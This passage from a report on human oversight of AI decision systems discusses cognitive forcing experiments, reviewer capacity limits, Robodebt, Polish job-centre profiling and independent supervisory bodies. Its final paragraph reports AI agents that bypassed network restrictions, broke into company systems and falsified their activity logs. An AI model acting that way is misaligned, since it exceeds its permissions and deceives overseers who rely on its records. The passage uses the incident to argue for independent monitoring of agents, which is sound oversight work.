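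In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, La Rosa and Beretta describe other designs that change what the machine offers. The machine can give several answers with a confidence score for each, decline to answer in a hard case, argue both sides, or show similar past cases.

### Waiting and judging first

Software designers normally want programs to respond quickly. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* that speed suits a word processor but perhaps not a tool that helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole. They found that people were better at assessing the algorithm's accuracy when it was slow.

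Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, drew on that result when they tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, and some of its suggestions were wrong. Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. A third had no AI. The other three groups each had a forcing step:

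- One had to click to see the suggestion.
- One had to choose first and could then revise the choice.
- One waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

People with a forcing step relied on wrong suggestions significantly less than people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. They still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. The main result combines all three forcing steps, so it gives only limited support for waiting on its own.

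Participants least liked the steps that most reduced overreliance. The steps mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", or motivation to think hard. An agency that introduced such a step might therefore help its most careful caseworkers but do little for those who approve everything without checking.

A bare delay may also lead people to draw unfounded conclusions about the machine. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may trust a slower answer too much if they assume it is better. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) reports the opposite effect for predictions. People think prediction is hard for humans, so a slow human forecaster seems to be making an effort, but they expect it to be easy for an algorithm, so they trust a slow one less. Either way, the delay changes people's trust without giving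 them any information about the case. If an agency adds a delay for the reviewer's benefit, it should tell her so rather than display a message that the computer is thinking.

### When the AI stops working

A harder test of judging before seeing the AI's answer appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians (18 of them final-year medical students) to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, recorded their own answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

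Each participant worked through four blocks of ten recordings. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and its on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. People who judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first, and in the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for the other group. The change in scores across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the last-block gap has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points because the groups were small and individual scores varied widely. This evidence is too weak to conclude that judging first does harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

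The participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were often right. The accuracy of their first answers stayed roughly level throughout, and once the AI began to fail, it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's answer. But their confidence in those first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

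This weakens the case for having a caseworker write down her view before she sees the machine's recommendation. Writing it down may well get her to think for herself, but she can still defer to the machine afterward.

The scores also show why the share of errors caught means little on its own. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so the two groups caught 52% and 65% of its errors. Both shares are above the 43.5% that the invented agency needs, but tossing a coin would have caught half. In the first block, where the AI was wrong one time in ten, an average score of 81% means that people rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers. If the agency's caseworkers did no better than that, its hold would lose money.

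This single experiment has several limitations. The blocks always came in the same order, few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. A doctor would also normally have the patient in the room. Schlicker and colleagues tested only one kind of forcing.

They recommend that hospitals and developers watch for malfunctions too, because these organizations can track results across many patients, while a busy doctor sees only a few. This is another reason for the benefits agency to check a random sample of its flags, since a caseworker who handles 40 files can easily miss a doubling of the error rate.

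### Spine X-rays and past cases

In a 2024 study, Federico Cabitza, Chiara Natali and several colleagues withheld the machine's answer altogether. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors each looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays. After a doctor had recorded a diagnosis, the software showed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that supported the doctor's view and one that went against it. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses. Eleven changes corrected a mistake and five introduced one, so total errors fell from 61 to 55, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Six of the ten specialists improved and none of the six trainees did, yet the trainees rated the similar X-rays as more useful than the specialists did.

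In an earlier study, the same group tried to make doctors suspicious of the AI. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors saw its diagnosis for each X-ray, followed by two similar cases that it had labelled the same way, one correctly and one wrongly. The researchers hoped the doctors would then consider how far to trust the AI on the current case. The doctors changed about 4% of their diagnoses, more often for the worse. Accuracy fell slightly, though the drop could again be due to chance. The more experienced doctors made most of the harmful changes, some of them abandoning answers that had been right, yet they found the examples more useful than their juniors did.

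In Buçinca's experiment, people disliked the steps that worked best, and here they valued examples that helped them little. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether a new review step is useful will learn how they feel about it, which matters for morale, but it will have to measure separately whether they catch more errors.

The Swiss comparison measured only the impressions of eleven radiologists, who used two prototypes on ten MRI cases each. One prototype gave a single diagnosis, and the other gave three or four possible diagnoses with evidence for each. The radiologists thought the second would fit more easily into their work and found it no harder to use, so a design that requires more thought need not irritate people. The preliminary results do not establish that the second prototype made them more accurate.

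### Why the results conflict

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if the evidence she has reveals it. Someone looking at a plate of food can see that the AI has overlooked the rice, but a faint heart murmur is easy to miss or imagine. A reviewer could not have learned from HMRC's flight records that someone had driven home across the Irish border, however long she thought about them.

People can also have evidence that an AI is wrong and not use it. In two experiments published in July 2026, physicians decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into more and less sensitive groups. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and for neither in the other. The physicians trusted the AI's groups and did not use the information that could have shown them the error.

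Part of the reason may be the effort that checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. If that holds for benefit claims, an agency would do better to put the payroll record beside the flag than to ask the caseworker to reflect. But explanations can also make people perform worse. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues gave 22 students logic puzzles with an AI's answers and explanations. The students did worse when the answer was right but the explanation was irrelevant than when both were good.

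Some questions are too hard to settle with an extra minute of thought. *AI Watchdog* also reports that three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. The steps probably failed because nobody can check in advance whether a patient will become violent, so a reviewer who doubts the AI's recommendation has little basis for a different judgment.

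Forcing people to think first is probably less effective under time pressure. La Rosa and Beretta warn that it may be useless or counterproductive when a decision is urgent. Time pressure cannot explain the heart-sound result, though, because those participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. That result counts against the idea that longer reviews alone would solve the problem.

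Irritation also has practical effects. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, too much disruption can overload people, lower their performance and reduce their trust in the system. A caseworker who resents a step also has a reason to get through it as quickly as possible.

A step that works in the first week may stop working once people are used to it. La Rosa and Beretta list habituation among the risks of badly designed friction, and doubt that results from one person with one AI will carry over to large organisations. Neither the heart-sound experiment nor the spine studies followed reviewers through months of routine work. An agency could test for habituation by planting known errors among the flags in the first and sixth months and comparing how many its caseworkers catch.

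### The Socratic Pause

Most of these experiments add one step to one decision. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, propose a fuller procedure for scientists who work with AI. An AI can produce a hypothesis, a method and the code to test it within minutes, but checking them takes far longer. They use "verification debt" to mean checks that are still undone when other work already depends on the result. They recommend treating an AI's contribution as provisional and keeping it on hold until a researcher has examined it.

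During the pause, the researcher follows five steps modelled on Socratic dialogue. She receives the AI's response as provisional, reflects on it by putting its main point in her own words, refines it by questioning its evidence and assumptions, re-states it if it needs correcting, and repeats the examination on the new version.

Two situations call for a pause at any stage of a project. One is that several conclusions rest on an assumption nobody has checked. The other is that the AI's contribution goes beyond the researcher's expertise. There are also four decision gates, at which the contribution takes on a new role:

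- picking one of the ideas that a brainstorm produced
- trying out a method
- presenting a result as a finding
- including that finding in a paper, a thesis or a proposal

These work as triggers for a pause. The first two situations are hard for the people in them to recognise, because they often don't know which of their assumptions are unchecked. The gates are easier to spot, and a colleague can see whether someone has passed one without stopping.

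The researcher turns the examination into a decision by following five steps whose initials spell PAUSE. Celik and Al-Hashimi illustrate the steps with an imaginary team that is about to try a robot controller on hardware. The team's AI designed the controller, which makes smaller errors in simulation.

1. **Pin down the claim.** The team specifies the operating conditions and adds a safety requirement, which a smaller average error does not satisfy by itself.
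2. **Ask and challenge.** It considers what a specialist would object to, and looks again at how it ran the simulation.
3. **Uncover assumptions and alternatives.** It finds that nobody compared the simulated sensor noise with the real sensors, and that the old controller had not received the same careful tuning as the new one.
4. **Scrutinise the evidence.** It measures the noise, reruns the simulation and schedules hardware tests.
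5. **Exercise judgement.** It can accept, revise, reject or defer the claim. It defers, because it has yet to make a fair comparison with the old controller, and it records what remains to be done.

The fourth step is the most promising because it has the researcher consult a source, run a test or make an observation outside the conversation with the AI. The physicians who judged first could compare the machine's judgment only with what they had heard themselves. Measuring the real sensors gives the robot team better grounds for keeping its view.

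Sometimes another machine can do the outside check. Celik and Al-Hashimi mention the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Independent researchers reported that the code compiled within hours, but they expect understanding it may take years. It would be absurd to require a pause long enough for people to follow every line before trusting the result. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, but that is a much smaller task.

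Nobody has yet shown that the Socratic Pause improves decisions. Celik and Al-Hashimi support it with Buçinca's experiment and with classroom research in which pupils gave more considered answers when the teacher waited after asking a question. They propose a controlled study that would compare the procedure with unrestricted use of AI, an ordinary checklist and a delay of the same length. The researchers would plant false premises and unsupported citations and count how many of these the participants carried forward. The comparison with a plain delay is especially useful because it would separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the extra time.

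Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that people could complete all five steps as a formality, or ask the AI to justify its own proposal. They therefore want others to judge a pause by the recorded check and its result. The benefits agency could adopt this rule without the rest of the procedure. A note such as "payroll record shows wages paid in Leeds last month" is evidence that the caseworker looked, and a supervisor can verify it.

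### Choosing to pause

Celik and Al-Hashimi would let software suggest a pause and let the researcher postpone it, which is unusual. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, examined 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026 and observed that AI decision aids that slow people down impose the pause, as cognitive forcing does. Akhtar thinks slowness is valuable only when people choose it, and would let them decide when the AI answers.

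The evidence for this preference is limited. Systems that let users set the pace scored higher on Akhtar's scale of support for reflection, but the scale rates a design's qualities and does not measure whether anyone decided better. Only 12 of the 134 systems involved people working with AI, and Akhtar selected the sample by hand. The two raters agreed on who set the pace in only 62% of cases before they discussed their differences. Akhtar's definition of reflective computing also deliberately excludes pauses meant to improve accuracy.

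A voluntary pause is reasonable for a scientist exploring ideas, since she bears many of the consequences of skipping it. At the benefits agency, the claimant bears the consequences when a caseworker skips the pause. A caseworker with 200 files and a weekly target will skip an optional pause when she is busiest, which is probably when she makes the most mistakes.

The agency could still give her some control over the pace. It could require her to record one check against an outside source before any suspension takes effect. She could choose the check and extend the hold if she is waiting for an answer. Her manager should not be able to shorten the hold.

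## How many cases people can really review

Suppose a caseworker has to check an outside record before every suspension, and this takes her 20 minutes per file. Reviewing the agency's 10,000 flags a month would then take 3,333 hours, but twenty caseworkers with 120 hours each have only 2,400. They can give every file 14.4 minutes, or they can give 7,200 files the full 20 minutes and leave the other 28% unread.

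Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as

**V × L ≤ C**

Reviewers have to skip or skim cases when V × L exceeds C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the reviewer time each case needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. Either way, they catch a smaller share of the errors. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

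Skimming is hard to see in an agency's own records. If 4% of the flags are wrong, there are 400 wrong suspensions a month. Caseworkers who catch 60% of them cancel 240 and miss 160. If haste halves their catch rate, they cancel 120 and miss 280. A manager who counts only cancellations will see the drop and conclude that the software has improved.

Skipping files is easier to notice than skimming them, but it is expensive because the agency lets unconfirmed suspensions lapse. Of the 2,800 unread suspensions, about 2,700 would have been correct. At the invented costs used earlier, letting those lapse costs some £1.3 million a month, while reviewing all 2,800 would cost £56,000. The agency should hire more caseworkers, but a manager who can't will be tempted to make the existing ones skim. Keeping the unread files in a queue is no better. After a year the queue would hold 33,600 files, nearly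 five months' work, and holds meant to last five days would last far longer.

### When the load outgrows the staff

Naito also proves a simple result about growth. Suppose capacity starts at s times the load, with s greater than 1. The load grows by a constant percentage g each year, while capacity grows by a constant amount, equal to a fraction a of its starting level. The load catches up with capacity after t years, where

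**(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)**

This eventually happens whenever g is positive, because the left side grows exponentially and the right side grows linearly. Extra capacity doesn't delay the overload for long. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years if there is no further hiring. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more. At 15% a year, the same doubling postpones the overload by about five years.

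The algebra is sound, but Naito calls the underlying limit an "uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". Nobody has estimated L and C from an institution's records and checked whether the quality of review falls when the load exceeds the limit. The result also assumes that growth never slows and hiring never speeds up. An organisation that can expand its trained workforce by 30% a year will keep up with a load growing at the same rate.

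Naito applies the argument to patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit work and AI makes it easy to write. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A benefits agency, by contrast, has a finite number of claimants, and its own software produces the flags. If its caseworkers have too many files, it is because someone at the agency decided to run the match on that scale.

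### Robodebt

Officials in Australia made such a decision with the Robodebt scheme. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the findings of the public inquiry into the scheme. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with their tax records. Its compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, spoke to recipients and could demand information from employers. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, around 14 times as many files as officers would have examined under the earlier process. To achieve the predicted savings, the department aimed "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on its side.

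Recipients had to go online and explain discrepancies that could be five years old. If they didn't, the software calculated a debt from their average income over the period. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore appear to have earned income while on benefits.

The department had good evidence that averaging was inaccurate. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond, so the software would probably calculate most debts from averages once the scheme ran at full scale.

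By 2014 the compliance branch was under growing pressure to do more reviews, and decision-makers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. In 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned that the process did not gather all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. In early 2017 a whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that a recipient or employer had already provided. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that some public servants felt silenced when they raised concerns.

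In 2017 the department restored a manual step before averaging, but the scheme did not shrink. The phase that began early that year included 681,292 reviews, according to the Australian Government's response to the inquiry, and most of the people affected entered the scheme during that phase. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

In Naito's terms, the department made the work fit its staff by cutting L almost to zero. Any organisation can do this, so the limit protects claimants only if somebody without a volume target decides how much checking a case requires. More staff alone would not have fixed Robodebt, because the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful. Officers applying the same rule by hand would have produced the same debts more slowly. But an officer with 20 minutes, the recipient's payslips and permission to use them could have found many of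 the errors.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. None of its recommendations ties the number of cases an agency opens to the number its staff can check.

### Fitting the work to the staff

If the invented agency hired eight more caseworkers, 30% growth would require another eight or nine within a year, and each would need training. During Robodebt, the department took on short-term staff to handle a surge in inquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes them as lacking the necessary expertise, a problem HMRC also had with its temporary workers. New reviewers immediately add working hours, but far fewer hours of review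 at the required depth.

Admitting fewer cases works immediately. The agency could limit the data match to 7,200 flags a month, the number its staff can review properly. But it would keep paying some people who are no longer entitled, and it would have to decide which flags to drop.

When an institution receives its work from outside, limiting how much it accepts restricts people's access to it. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In November 2026 the conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about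 800 for each previous edition. The limit might have kept the number from being higher, but it can't stop more authors from submitting.

People can also respond by putting more into each submission, so that L rises while V stays the same. Naito proposes a score based on things a computer can count, such as a patent application's pages, claims and references. Applicants with a high score, or with more submissions than their allowance, would have to give up some of their own time. In one version, they would wait for hours at an office that verifies their identity. Naito includes this version only to show that such a system is possible and doesn't recommend it as it stands, because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the score and a limit on submissions together delayed overload by a median of three years compared with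 strengthening review alone. Most of the simulated cases lost that advantage if applicants learned to game the score within about six years.

A simpler part of the proposal may be more useful. The institution fixes reviewers' hours and the depth of review, and carries over unfinished cases. This doesn't shorten the queue, but everyone can see a queue and argue about it, whereas it is very hard to notice when reviewers skim cases.

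Reviewing only selected cases was roughly what the Australian department did before Robodebt, when officers looked at the files with the largest discrepancies. Somebody has to choose those cases before anyone has read them. If the software sends people only the flags it rates as uncertain, nobody will review the mistakes it rates as certain. An agency can reduce this risk by adding a random sample and by always selecting cases where an error would do the most harm, such as a suspension that would leave a family with no other income. It should also decide openly what happens to the files nobody reads, because letting those suspensions take effect saves money by stopping payments to families whose cases no one has checked.

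One AI system could also check another. Naito objects that the checker makes mistakes too, so an accountable person has to verify its work, which brings back the shortage of reviewers. This objection seems too strong, because a person can test the checker on a sample of cases without repeating all its work, much as an employer doesn't redo everything an accountant does. The more serious risk is that both systems make the same mistakes, as when two models given only flight records both miss the family that came home by road.

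Some checks don't need AI or judgement. If the agency's software compared each flag with payroll records and removed 22% of them, as HMRC's late check did, 7,800 would remain. Reviewing those would take 2,600 hours, only 200 more than the caseworkers have. Naito's argument excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish that an answer is correct, and an agency would do well to look for such checks before it rations review time.

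More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem either. Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half. Anyone who watches only the error rate would miss this increase. However, the extra approvals may also do a lot of good, and a regulator would have to weigh that against the harm.

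### What reviewing does to the reviewer

The limit is based on the assumption that an hour of review is equally useful every year. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When engineers automate a process, they leave the operator to monitor a system that usually works and to take over when it fails in an unfamiliar way. People are bad at monitoring, and operators lose the skills they need to take over because they get less practice as the automation improves.

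*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users who approve one request after another stop paying attention, which is called approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Beginners may never acquire the skills needed to notice a mistake.

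Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

Much of their evidence is indirect, such as programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether a reviewer catches fewer errors after a year. More direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel, the share of their unaided examinations that found one fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop, but it is large enough to take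 seriously.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise actions that way. The reply applies less well to a benefits caseworker, who judges one file at a time and has days for each. Her skills are more likely to fade because she sees only flagged files and stops making full assessments herself.

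Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks and planted errors, with a rest or retraining for reviewers who miss them. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Most of these measures take time away from reviewing. If the agency's caseworkers spent a tenth of their hours assessing claims from scratch, capacity would fall to 2,160 hours, or about 13 minutes a file. Managers under pressure will probably see cutting that time as an easy saving, because the loss of skill would take months or years to show.

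### Fewer readings, more cancers

A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows that AI can both reduce reviewers' work and improve their results. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to reading with AI support.

The AI gave each woman's examination a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every examination, and a second also read those that scored 10, the highest risk. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

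In the interim results, screening with AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In the full results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that emerged between screenings were 12% less common, but this difference could be due to chance.

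These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI makes human review worse, but they don't contradict the evidence on automation bias. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists can be misled in those cases and still find more cancers overall if the AI is right often enough. The trial measured the overall result, which matters more to a woman deciding whether to attend screening.

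The trial also does not refute Naito, who explicitly excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. A screening programme decides how many women to invite, so AI did not greatly increase the number of images the radiologists received. Each woman's images were also already being read twice, so one reading could be dropped. Because these radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, the trial cannot establish whether the next generation will be as good.

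The benefits agency could also divide its 2,400 hours unevenly, although it has no second reading to drop. If caseworkers gave 10 minutes to each of the 9,000 flags that seemed least likely to be wrong, they would have 54 minutes for each of the other 1,000, enough to telephone the claimant and wait for an employer to call back. This helps only if the agency can tell which flags are likely to be wrong. The Swedish software could learn from past mammograms with known outcomes. An agency would first have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of its flags, including ones that looked safe, and record which suspensions were mistaken.

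## Who can say no, and how the reviewing body is protected

Even if a caseworker finds the payslip that proves a flag wrong, she can't help the family if her manager won't let her cancel the suspension. Some clerks in Poland's job centres worked under roughly these conditions between 2014 and 2019.

The Polish government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that it scored each person on 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. About 30% went into the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. Clerks could overrule the software, but early figures suggest they did so in just under 1% of cases. The main reason was a lack of time to consider its choices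 in detail, but clerks also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

A low override rate does not prove that the clerks were wrong to agree, since they would rarely need to override software that was right 99% of the time. But 44% of job centres told the government that the system was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. Staff who had a poor opinion of the tool apparently still passed on nearly all its results.

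People outside the job centres ended the scheme, which the clerks who met jobseekers had been in no position to stop. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, went to court for details of how the scheme worked and published the scoring rules. The national audit office found the scheme ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner then challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it could use. That objection would have applied even if the scheme had put every jobseeker in the right group.

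When Covid-19 prevented exams in 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades to each school's past results. About 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, and Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Schools had submitted their predictions by mid-June and students received their grades on 13 August, which left two months to intervene. A longer pause would have given the advisers more time, but they still could not have changed how the algorithm was used. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after publication, when students protested.

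### Free to disagree

Participants in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were free to overrule the machine. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. Each professional saw 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well or repaid a lot.

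About a third of the professionals worked alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Without AI they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The professionals often overruled the AI, but not in a way that removed its bias. When it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following its advice.

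EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that professionals often put their company's interests before fairness. The finding comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, too few to establish how common the attitude is. It is still plausible, because the volunteers saw their role as representing their employer. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. A benefits caseworker may similarly treat a savings target as part of her job unless someone with authority tells her otherwise.

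### Four conditions, and where time fits

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
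- Self-control: they can choose any available course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus the right intentions.

The Polish clerks could refuse the software's choice. Where a manager had banned them from refusing, this option was close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The clerks also had too little time to learn enough about each case, and they had a reason to agree with the software because they feared their supervisors.

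Sterz and colleagues argue that time pressure can undermine the four conditions, though time is not itself one of them. A person with only a few seconds may not learn enough or, in an extreme case, may not manage to press the button. They accept that a split-second reaction can count as effective oversight, as when a supervisor hits the stop button just before a factory robot would have injured someone.

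That is reasonable for the robot, because the danger is obvious at a glance. Learning enough about a benefits file takes 20 minutes and sometimes a telephone call, so the caseworker needs time even if it is only a means to knowledge. Listing time separately is also useful in practice, because a manager can halve the minutes per file without changing the caseworker's training, screen or formal authority, and an inspector who checked only the four conditions could easily miss the change. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but adds that organisations should provide enough time for review.

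The list also omits independence, although independence affects intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager whose duty to pick the best job candidates may conflict with the duty to check that the selection is fair. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. For example, a better screen will not help much if a caseworker's promotion depends on savings.

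### Approval before adoption

Ben Green (2022) doubts that improving the reviewer's position will be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, require human discretion, or require "meaningful" human involvement, and found two faults in them.

The policies expect people to tell when an algorithm is wrong. Most of the evidence suggests that people do this badly, so their overrides often make decisions worse. American judges, for instance, have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

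The policies also make bad systems look safe and give their owners someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would therefore have the main check take place in two stages, before an agency adopts an algorithm. First, the agency would write a report justifying its use. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. A decision that needs little discretion could be mostly automated if the algorithm has proved reliable. A decision that needs a lot should stay with people, who might use a trustworthy algorithm if research showed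 that it helped them. An agency that planned to rely on human reviewers would have to test whether they could do the job, first in experiments with laypeople and then with staff like its own.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body would decide whether to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

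This proposal's best feature is that the agency has to prove its reviewers catch mistakes. The Swedish breast-screening trial is the kind of evidence Green asks for, and it shows that people and AI can sometimes pass such a test. But a council approves a system only once, and agencies change their systems afterwards. A council might well have approved HMRC's scheme as it ran in the pilot, with the early payroll check. Approval would have helped only if it had covered that check and lapsed when HMRC dropped it.

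A council that approves a data match also can't know that one family will drive home from Dublin. Green doesn't propose to abolish human review. The benefits agency would need both caseworkers to examine files and a separate body to examine the scheme and protect the caseworkers' time and authority.

### Designing a body that can stop things

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees, and OpenAI committed to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but say an evaluator who has only this access and the right to publish is an auditor. They want a supervisor with independent funding and the power to halt certain actions. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. Most of their design would also suit a board overseeing the benefits agency's data match.

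A supervisor's independence can be tested by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension. Under one proposal, all the participating companies would pay into a common fund managed by a separate body. No contributor could supply more than 20% of that body's money. Its members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. A government agency has no rival companies to share the cost, but a legislature could appoint the board and fix its budget for several years. A single long term would probably protect members better than a short renewable one, because a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it.

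The board needs original records and people who can interpret them. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had also falsified their activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a separate monitoring system should record what an agent does. They also propose publishing every limit on the supervisor's access, so that exceptions cannot grow unnoticed.

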